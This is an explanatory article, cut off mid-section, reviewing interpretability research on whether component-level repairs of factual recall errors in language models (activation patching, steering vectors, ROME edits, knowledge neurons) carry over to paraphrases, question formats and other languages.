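# Do component-level repairs of recall errors in language models carry over to paraphrases, other question formats and other languages?

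## Recall errors, repairs and how transfer is measured

Large language models sometimes get a factual question wrong even though they answer it correctly when it is worded differently. This is a recall error, in which the model learned the answer in training but fails to produce it. Researchers try to trace recall errors to particular parts of the network and correct them there. Such a correction is called a repair, and transfer is how well it works on prompts that were not used to find or fit it. A repair that worked for only one phrasing would have little practical use and would cast doubt on the diagnosis behind it.

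In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented pairs of countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested. It was right 3.9% of the time after "X's capital is" and never after "- Capital of X:", as in a bulleted list. Accuracy on the list form stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the same sentences. But when the researchers copied the model's internal state just before the answer from the prompt that worked into the run that failed, accuracy on the list form rose to 96.3%, showing that the model had already stored the capitals.

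Facts that a model learns in ordinary training behave like this too, if less starkly. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), the older model BERT-large correctly completed one phrasing of a fact with "Amsterdam" but completed two paraphrases with "Madagascar" and "Luxembourg". In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such failures are, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in roughly its original context, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Two of the four questions swapped subject and answer, which is harder for models, so the failure rate due to rewording alone is probably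 lower.

### From question to answer

The models in question are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network keeps a running vector that passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention heads add information that they carry over from other tokens, in these models always earlier ones. An MLP layer, a small feed-forward network made up of many neurons, adds something that it computes from the one token's own state. So, for every token and layer:

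new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The model predicts the next word from the last token's state after the final layer. Each layer adds its output to the running state, so a researcher can change one term in the sum, let the later layers run as usual, and see how the output changes. A component is any part that a researcher can change separately in this way: an attention head, an MLP neuron, an MLP layer, or the running state at one layer and token. A model's route for a given prompt is the set of components it uses to get from that prompt to its answer.

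Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the usual three-step account of that route in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J completed correctly.

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject. By the middle of the network, the state at the last token of "Beats Music" encodes many things associated with the company. Switching off a run of early MLP layers at that token removed about 88% of these associations; doing the same to attention removed less than 30%.
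2. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking this flow of information cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the one attribute that the relation calls for. In 68% of the queries, attention output at the last token already pointed to the final answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the same steps in more detail on one narrow task, in which Pythia 2.8B named the sport of 1,500 athletes. MLP layers 2 to 6 did most of the lookup at the athlete's name, and did it almost as well when the prompt contained only the name. A few attention heads then extracted the sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name with a simple linear readout built from one of those heads, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

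Both studies looked at answers that the model got right. For wrong answers, Yao, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that either no attention head effectively moves the subject's information to the last token, or a head moves the wrong information there. If that is the usual fault, the heads are the components to repair.

The three steps are a simplification, though. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond only to the relation and promote a range of plausible answers whatever the subject is. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the answer is available. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this set nearly always contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and for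 over 80% of facts the search found a second set that also sufficed. It remains unclear whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation. If they do, a recall error means that more than one route to the answer has failed.

### Activation patching

Most of the evidence about routes comes from activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and save the model's internal activity as it runs on the first. They then run the model on the second, replacing one component's activity with the saved values, and measure how far the output moves towards the first prompt's city. They repeat this for each component of interest.

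To find what could restore a correct answer, researchers copy from a "clean" run, which gives that answer, into a "corrupted" run, which does not. They usually report a normalized recovery score, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, writes as:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's performance on the clean prompt's answer, such as its probability. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Dividing by the gap matters because the gap varies widely between models, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage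 points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, brought back an average of 8.7 points. Dividing the second average by the first gives a recovery score of about 0.47.

Copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each produce the answer alone, corrupting only one has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. This may explain why two papers disagree about Qwen models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched components off and found recall concentrated in early attention layers, whereas *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* restored them and found early MLP layers to be the main site, with attention second.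 The choice of metric and corruption method can also change the result, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

What the two prompts have in common matters more for repairs, because patching detects only components that handle the difference between them. Meng and colleagues garbled the subject and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so their method finds where the model processes the subject. Jang and colleagues instead compared different wordings of a question about the same subject, which shows where the wording matters. In their tests, replacing the state at the country's name did nothing, while replacing the state just before the answer restored nearly everything. A localization, meaning any procedure that assigns a fact or an error to particular components, can thus be correct about where a model looks up a fact and still miss the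 cause of a recall error. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results are evidence only about the prompts tested. Whether a repair carries over to other prompts therefore has to be tested separately.

### Four kinds of intervention

Patching can itself serve as a repair, but it is hard to use in practice because it needs a successful run to copy from. A state copied from late in the network may also contain the answer, in which case the patch would supply the answer rather than repair recall. Jang and colleagues checked for this by copying the state from a question about a different country. Accuracy on the list form still reached 95.1%, so the patch must have supplied something other than the capital.

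A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the model's running state at a chosen layer, and it doesn't require a successful run. Jang and colleagues built theirs from the difference between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", averaged over country names, so it contained nothing about capitals. Adding it just before the answer raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%.

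Researchers can also adjust chosen attention heads by scaling their output or by retraining only their weights. But a head that supports the right answer in one set of prompts may do so through something other than recall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) strengthened heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer when the prompt contains a false one. These heads appeared to suppress copying from the prompt in general. On prompts where the true answer was not part of the subject's name, the modified model gave neither the true nor the false answer in 45% of cases.

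The last kind of intervention rewrites an MLP weight matrix. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a lookup table. The key is the activity pattern that the subject's name produces there, and the value is a vector that makes the model give the desired answer. ROME changes the matrix so that this key yields this value, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. Unlike a patch or a steering vector, the change stays in the model after the run.

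### Repairs and knowledge edits

Meng and colleagues used ROME to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. This is a knowledge edit, because it wrote in an answer the model had never stored. A repair starts from a diagnosis of an error and brings out an answer the model already stores. The same technique can serve both purposes, so the results are easy to misread. If a researcher finds a recall error and uses ROME to install the correct answer, the model will then answer correctly, but ROME could have installed a false answer just as easily. Success on the original prompt therefore does little to confirm the diagnosis.

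Edits are still informative about transfer, and researchers have tested far more edits than repairs on reworded prompts. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) list survival under rephrasing among the standard criteria for a good edit. If every wording of a question passed through the edited weights and produced the same key there, the new answer would appear under every wording. If it fails to appear under some, those wordings either bypass the edited site or reach it with different activity, and a repair at that site would face the same problem. Ablation, which switches a component off, gives similar indirect evidence. If removing a head ruins the answer in one wording but not in another, the head belongs to only the first wording's route.

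The analogy is weak where an edit works through mechanisms that ordinary recall does not use. Benz and colleagues followed GPT-2 XL layer by layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, a token associated with South Africa first appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. This is a single example, but an answer that appears fifteen layers earlier is unlikely to have come through the model's usual pathway. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that after a ROME edit, attention heads in later layers carried the new information from the edited layer to the last token, much as in ordinary recall. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) raises a related puzzle. If a model can retrieve a fact through several pathways, changing one layer should not be enough to override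 it, but it often is. An edit may succeed by outweighing the other pathways, which a weaker repair would leave in place.

An edit also has to displace a correct answer that the model already gave, perhaps firmly, whereas a repair can draw on a correct answer that is present somewhere in the network. An edit's failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence against the transfer of repairs than it first appears, and an edit that does transfer may do so partly because the intervention was strong.

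### Four changes of prompt

The prompt can change in wording, format, surrounding text or language. A change in wording rephrases the same kind of question, as when "The capital of X is" becomes "X's capital is".

Changing the format of a question changes the model's task, which may be to complete a sentence, answer a direct question, fill in a list entry or choose from a set of options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that models failed multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open form. Replacing only the correct option with a paraphrase raised accuracy on a science test by about 8% for a model with one billion parameters and about 14% for models with three and eight billion. These gains overstate how many of the errors were due to phrasing alone, because the experimenters picked the paraphrase that the model scored highest and left the wrong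 options unchanged, which favoured the correct option.

When the question stays the same, the effect of the surrounding text depends on its content. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, thirty tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made almost no difference. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept a false correction to something they had answered correctly, then asked again. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation in its context, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced that conversation. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study showed no reliable difference. Some of Llama's errors may come from deference to the user, which a repair aimed at lookup would not fix.

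Translating a prompt changes nearly every token, often including the subject's name. Heimersheim and Nanda give "Il Colosseo è dentro" as an example of a prompt that differs from the English one in language but may rely on the same recall machinery, though this needs to be tested.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how well a repair carries over across such changes, using only facts that the model gets wrong on both the original prompt and the new one. It is the share of these errors that the repair fixes on the new prompt, divided by the share it fixes on the original. A ratio of 1 means the repair fixes as many of these errors on the new prompt as on the original, and a ratio of 0 means it fixes none on the new prompt.

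An example with invented numbers shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a model gets 200 facts wrong in the original wording. In a rewording, the unrepaired model gets 80 of them right and 120 wrong. A repair fitted on the original wording fixes 72 of those 120 facts (60%) in the original wording and 24 (20%) in the rewording. It also breaks 8 of the 80 answers that were right in the rewording.

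| Facts that fail on the original wording | Number | Right on the rewording before the repair | Right on the rewording after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also fail on the rewording | 120 | 0 | 24 |
| Succeed on the rewording | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 96 |

Raw accuracy on the reworded prompts is now 96 out of 200, or 48%, compared with 60% on the original wording. The 48% overstates transfer because three quarters of those 96 answers were already correct before the repair. The net gain on the rewording is only 16 facts, and the transfer ratio is 20% divided by 60%, or one third.

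The ratio alone is not enough to judge a repair. It does not count the 8 broken answers, which must be reported separately. It also means little when the repair barely works. For example, a repair that fixes 3 of the 120 errors on each wording has a perfect ratio but is useless. Whether a ratio of one third is poor or close to the best available depends on how many errors a native repair, fitted on the new wording, would fix.

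Jang and colleagues' results with a steering vector give a rough transfer ratio, with the list form as the original prompt and "The capital of X:" as the new one. Without the vector, the model got 0% of facts right on the list form and 2.4% on the new prompt, so counting only the facts it failed on both changes little. The vector raised accuracy to 92.1% on the list form and 98.3% on the new prompt, for a transfer ratio of about 1.07. The test was lenient because both prompts end in a colon and the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each.

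## The view that a repair fixes only one route to a fact

On one view of recall errors, which components produce an answer depends more on how the question is worded than on the fact being recalled. A model that can complete both "The capital of X is" and "X's capital is" would then reach the answer by two routes with little in common. A researcher who diagnoses and repairs an error on the first wording would leave the second route unchanged, even if the diagnosis is correct for that prompt.

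If this view is right, how well a repair carries over to a new wording should depend on how many components the new wording's route to the fact shares with the original route. Where the routes don't overlap, the repair should fail, but one fitted on the new wording should still work and should involve different components. The main evidence for this view comes from ablations, knowledge edits and circuit tracing rather than from repairs of recall errors.

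### The original claim about knowledge neurons

In an early paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed instead that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact, whatever the wording. They looked for these "knowledge neurons" in BERT, using sentences with the answer left blank. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the right answer's probability is to that neuron, then adds up the results into a score. A high score means the neuron strongly influences the answer to that prompt.

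Some high-scoring neurons respond to grammar or to particular words. To exclude them, Dai and colleagues scored neurons on eight or nine wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most wordings, starting from a cut-off of 70%. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The researchers also tried to install a different answer by rewriting the neurons' weights, and it became the model's first choice for 34% of facts, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons.

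The filter is based on the assumption that every wording of a fact uses the same neurons. It discards any neuron that matters for only one wording, so the method could not have found wording-specific neurons even if they were common. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the search and, like Dai and colleagues, adjusted the cut-off until two to five neurons remained. For facts about a person's field of work, the final cut-off was about 52% of wordings, so a neuron could count as carrying a fact without scoring highly on almost half of them.

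### Comparing the neurons found for each wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, removed the filter. They located neurons for each wording separately and measured how far the resulting lists agreed. The study, which they revised in February 2025, covers 27,610 facts of 36 kinds and three models: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact they calculated a consistency score:

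consistency score = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

A stricter score would count only the neurons found for every wording. Chen and colleagues chose the looser score so that a few localization errors would not make a fact look inconsistent.

Suppose, for example, that the method finds neurons a, b, c and d for "The capital of X is"; a, e, f and g for "X's capital is"; and b, h, i and j for "The capital city of X is". Two of the ten different neurons (a and b) appear on more than one list, so the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The stricter score would be zero, because no neuron appears on all three lists.

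Chen and colleagues classed a fact as consistent if its score was above 0.1 and as inconsistent if it was below. The invented fact counts as consistent, even though eight of its ten neurons appear for only one wording. It would count as inconsistent if, for example, each of the three lists held seven neurons and only one neuron appeared in two of them, which would give a score of 1/20, or 0.05.

Chen and colleagues tried three localization methods, and all three classed the same 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b, the largest model, as inconsistent. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 42% for GPT-2. Even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored only 0.16 to 0.19 on average, depending on the method, while the inconsistent ones averaged 0.03.

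### Erasing one wording's neurons

The lists could differ simply because the localization method is unreliable, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered. They set the weights corresponding to the neurons found for one wording to zero, then checked whether the model could still answer that wording and the others. This is an ablation rather than a repair. The table gives the share of prompts that the model got wrong afterwards. The last column divides the share for the other wordings by the share for the original wording, much as the transfer ratio does for repairs.

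| Model | Class of fact | Wrong on the original wording | Wrong on other wordings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

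This is the best evidence for the view. For inconsistent facts, erasing the listed neurons harmed the original wording about as often as it did for consistent facts, but it left the other wordings almost unaffected. This suggests that the lists were not mere noise, because erasing irrelevant neurons should have done little harm to any wording. The neurons mattered mainly for the wording that the researchers had used to find them.

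Knowledge edits showed the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues used the neurons to insert a new answer in LLaMA3-8b, the edit worked on the original wording for 29% of inconsistent facts and on other wordings for 8%. For consistent facts, the figures were 30% and 29%.

The researchers then erased every neuron found for any wording of a fact. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the error rate on other wordings rose from 4% to 40%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, compared with 18% for consistent facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent fact has no small, fixed set of neurons, so affecting its recall under every wording means altering a great many neurons. General damage may explain much of the effect, because the larger erasure also disrupted half of the model's answers to unrelated questions, up from a tenth. A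 model that damaged could easily fail 40% of the paraphrases even if few of the erased neurons were related to the fact.

These edits often failed on the original wording too, but even edits that reliably work on the original wording can fail when it changes. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer about whom to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The edited model's answer was still a dentist when the prompt used "tooth pain" instead. In their larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, ROME edits succeeded on the original prompt at least 96% of the time but did much worse on synonyms and on reversed statements such as "Ottawa is the capital of". This is partly due to ROME's design, because another name for the same thing may produce a different key.

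An experiment by Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, gives more mixed support. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J either through the subject or through the relation, such as "is the capital of". Edits through the relation succeeded on 91–100% of relation tests, but on only 16–31% of tests that approached the same facts through the subject. Edits through the subject succeeded on 91–97% of relation tests. If the two routes were fully separate, edits would not transfer in either direction, so at least some edits must have changed something that both kinds of test use.

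### How attention might select the neurons

Chen and colleagues propose that, if a fact has different neurons for different wordings, attention determines which of them respond to a given prompt. In their illustration, one question about China's capital activates a set of neurons that produces "Beijing", while the set for a paraphrase of the question stays almost inactive.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that receive unusually high attention in a particular head, and weakened or strengthened that attention. Weakening it lowered both the activity of the neurons found for that wording and the probability of the right answer. The activity of neurons found for other wordings, and of randomly chosen neurons, hardly changed. Strengthening the attention affected the answer much less than weakening it did. Their explanation is that attention had already selected the right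 neurons, so there was little room for improvement.

This suggests that a recall error might arise when, under one wording, attention fails to activate the neurons that lead to the answer, although it activates suitable ones under another. There would then be no reason to expect a repair that corrected attention for the first wording to help with a third.

The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the neurons depend on information carried by attention. Chen and colleagues report that the neurons for other wordings were barely active to begin with, so weakening attention could not reduce their activity much. Better evidence that attention selects the neurons would come from redirecting it so that one wording activated another wording's neurons and still produced the answer.

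### Circuits that change with the template

More recent evidence comes from tracing whole circuits, meaning the components a model uses on a prompt and the connections between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a name-completion task. A typical prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which the model should complete with "Kelly". Because the answer is in the prompt, the task can show whether wording changes a model's route to an answer, but not whether the same happens when the model must recall a fact.

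The method starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right name. For each attention head among them, it identifies which earlier components caused the head to attend where it did, and repeats this step back through the network. Each connection carries a signal, a small part of one component's output that a later head responds to. The researchers traced a circuit for each of 3,000 prompts, made from 15 sentence templates with the two names in either order. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits and grouped similar ones.

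The circuits fell into families that differed from model to model. In GPT-2 Small, they split into two groups according to the order of the names, and the rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that depended on the wording. Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, showed neither pattern clearly. Rewording a prompt may therefore change the route in one model but not in another, and a researcher could not tell in advance which rewordings a repair would still work for.

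Different circuits often shared components. In GPT-2 Small, one attention head in layer 9 helps move the right name to the end of the sentence, whichever name comes first. When the right name comes second, as in the example above, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the layer 9 head responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The combined signals that guide the head's attention in the two cases point in roughly opposite directions.

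Whether a repair transfers therefore depends on where it intervenes. Strengthening the output of the layer 9 head might help with both name orders, since both use it. If the repair instead strengthens the mark for "second item", it would help with one order and could do harm with the other. A repair can fail to transfer even when the original and new prompts use the same component, if the repair changes a signal that only one of them uses.

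Two further results suggest that the routes differ less than the families imply. The families were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by their heads and MLP layers, without the connections and signals. When they examined two families in Pythia closely, they found nearly the same heads carrying nearly the same signals in both. One of the few differences was extra activity in one circuit, probably because its template contains "to" twice.

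Franco and colleagues also traced mGPT, a multilingual model, on 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same attention heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language, because some of the signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation with grammatical distance was 0.83, but this comes from only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

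It is unclear how far this applies to facts. The method cannot trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal, and in the usual account of recall, MLP layers retrieve the facts. Franco and colleagues traced Gemma-2 2B as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas, but they did not compare the resulting circuit with circuits for other wordings. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) addresses facts directly by searching for components that a model needs for a given fact in one question format but not in others.

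### Weaknesses in the case

Chen and colleagues' erasures mostly failed even on the wording they were meant for. LLaMA3-8b still answered about two thirds of the original prompts after losing the neurons that supposedly produced those answers. The localization must have missed much of the route, or the model had a second route for the same prompt. The contrast between consistent and inconsistent facts therefore rests on the minority of erasures that worked. Niu and colleagues cite similarly low figures from an earlier evaluation of knowledge edits, in which rewriting knowledge neurons changed the model's answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases.

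The share of inconsistent facts also depends on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.1 themselves. When they used a standard statistical method to choose it instead, the share that all three localization methods classed as inconsistent rose from 42% to 53% in GPT-2 and fell from 77% to 70% in LLaMA3-8b. They argue that 0.1 is a very low bar for consistency, so their figures are conservative. They also tried cut-offs from 0.04 to 0.80 and found inconsistent facts at every one. This shows that such facts exist, but not that 0.1 is a natural dividing point. They also report that the average scores of the two classes differ significantly, but this was bound to happen because they had sorted the facts by score.

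The three localization methods are all versions of integrated gradients, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Integrated gradients can also pick out neurons that have little to do with any particular fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied this method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust the model's predictions in general and do not store facts. The test was small and covered a single layer, but it shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing the fact. Causal tracing, the main alternative for locating facts, can be unstable. Two circuits that look different may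 also be interchangeable.

Erasing an answer is also not the reverse of repairing an error. If a model still gives an erased answer when the question is paraphrased, this may show only that it has a backup route. A repair needs just one working route, and it may act at a point that several routes share. This may be why Jang and colleagues' steering vector carried over between two list-like prompts. They added it just before the answer, where separate routes may already have merged.

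Chen and colleagues came closest to a repair by strengthening neurons as well as suppressing them. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for one wording affected the answer to that wording far more than neurons found for other wordings did, averaged over both changes. This supports the view, but they measured shifts in the probability of an answer, not whether wrong answers became right.

Results from their improved editing method suggest the opposite. The method favours neurons that score highly across all the wordings of a fact and penalizes those whose scores vary. Erasing the neurons it chose for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b led to errors on 34% of original prompts and 30% of paraphrases, while perplexity rose by only 9%. Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but it also means that many supposedly inconsistent facts have neurons that matter for several wordings,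 which a search based on a single wording had missed. The result is not strictly evidence of transfer, because the method chose its neurons using the same paraphrases later used to test them.

The neurons researchers find seem to depend on what they hold constant during the search. Dai and colleagues held the fact constant and found neurons for facts, whereas the neurons Chen and colleagues found by holding the wording constant were specific to wordings. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) held the subject constant and varied what the prompts asked about it. For only some subjects, this search found a few neurons in early layers through which the model seems to access facts about them. The paper links these neurons to a single representation of the subject that can persist across aliases, misspellings and translation. A repair there could work for many wordings if the error lay in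 recognizing the subject and not in a later step.

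## The view that the fact is shared and only access to it fails

A language model may store each fact once and use it for every wording, format and language. Recall errors would then occur either before retrieval, when the model fails to identify the subject or the requested attribute, or after it, when the model retrieves the answer but fails to express it in the required form. Repairing the faulty step should work for every prompt that fails at that step, including prompts the researcher never tested.

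On this view, a repair may still not transfer, because prompts that rely on the same stored fact can fail for different reasons. Suppose a model fails on a misspelt name because it does not recognize the person, and fails on a Korean prompt because it cannot turn the answer into Korean. Strengthening its recognition of the name would fix only the first failure. To support the view, an experiment therefore has to show that both prompts rely on the same fact and fail for the same reason.

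### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues found that rarity affected leading models' access to facts much more than their storage of them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

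Results were similar for questions that swap subject and answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. But none of the 13 models in the study did noticeably worse on reversed questions when choosing from a list of options, so they could recognize links that they often failed to produce.

Letting the models reason before answering also helped mainly with facts they had encoded. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model reach what it has stored. The result fits the shared-fact view, but it also fits the view that each wording has its own route, because a model that reasons may restate the question in a wording that works.

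The study also compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural rewordings, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall performance, so they do not show that a model failing to recall a fact under one wording also fails under the other. A model could score equally well on both wordings while missing different facts in each.

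In smaller models, many errors occur because the model has not encoded the fact. Gemma3 with one billion parameters had not encoded 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version had not encoded 23%. Researchers who study model internals mostly use small models, so they cannot assume that a model that answers wrongly has encoded the correct answer.

### Neurons that recognize a subject

The early-layer neurons that *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* links to particular subjects could be a shared way in to stored facts. To find them in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activity at the last token of the name. They expressed each value relative to the neuron's usual activity on generic prompts, then calculated a score:

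stability score = (mean activity)² / standard deviation of activity

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the subject's name and its response stays about the same whatever the prompt asks. For 99% of the 200 subjects tested, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers.

Two interventions tested whether these neurons matter. The first multiplied a neuron's activity by a negative number, which reverses its effect. Doing this to the neuron for Barack Obama lowered a measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly specific for 131 of the 200 subjects.

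The second intervention replaced the subject's name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average state of many subjects, and then activated the missing subject's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five candidates for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when another subject's neuron was activated. The 63.3% figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the activation strength that worked best for each subject, but the difference is large.

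The test used only questions that the model already answered correctly when it saw the name, so this was not a repair. There is also less evidence that these neurons represent an identity rather than a word. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" shared a top neuron, as did forms of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages, but the tests of spelling, acronyms and translation covered only these three names. In the full list of neurons, "Japan" shares its top neuron with "Empire of Japan", "Madrid" with the football club "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" with "Helen of Troy". The two names in each pair end in the same word, where the researchers measured activity, so some of the neurons may respond mainly to that word. The effects were also weaker in the other six models tested.

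### Recall through English

The case for shared facts draws most heavily on models that work in several languages. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method for reading a model's intermediate states as words. To make its prediction, a model multiplies its final state by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to the state after an earlier layer:

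token probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*<sub>*l*</sub>))

Here *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the running state after layer *l*, norm rescales it as the model does before its final prediction, *W* is the output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A researcher can repeat this at every layer to see which words are most probable there and at which layer the eventual answer becomes the most probable.

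Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the lens on Llama-3.1-70B as it wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake. Before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun". Small grammatical words did not pass through English. In Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but for 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages.

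Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards chosen topics, and steering vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from sentences in the language the model was writing. If the same were true of facts, a repair fitted in English could work better than one fitted in the language being tested. In a separate test on capital cities, they blended the internal states from a Dutch and an English version of the same question. Accuracy stayed between the Dutch and English levels, as one would expect if both states contained the same fact plus a marker for the language.

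In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" was the leading answer in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". Averaged over many recall errors in 12 languages, the right answer rose through the middle layers much as it did when the model succeeded. A wrong answer in the language of the prompt overtook it only in the last few layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that models usually find the fact in a space shared by all languages and fail when converting it to the language of the prompt.

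In BLOOM-560M, a model with more varied training data, the words in the middle layers came from several European languages, so the shared space need not be English. This matters little for transfer, because a repair to a shared space should carry over regardless of which language the space most resembles. A more serious limitation is that the logit lens shows which words a state resembles, not whether the model uses those words to reach its answer. Averages over errors also cannot show how many errors follow the pattern.

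### Two vectors for errors in other languages

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B to count and repair these errors. It used 2,862 prompts, covering each of 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's main instrument. The model answered 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly.

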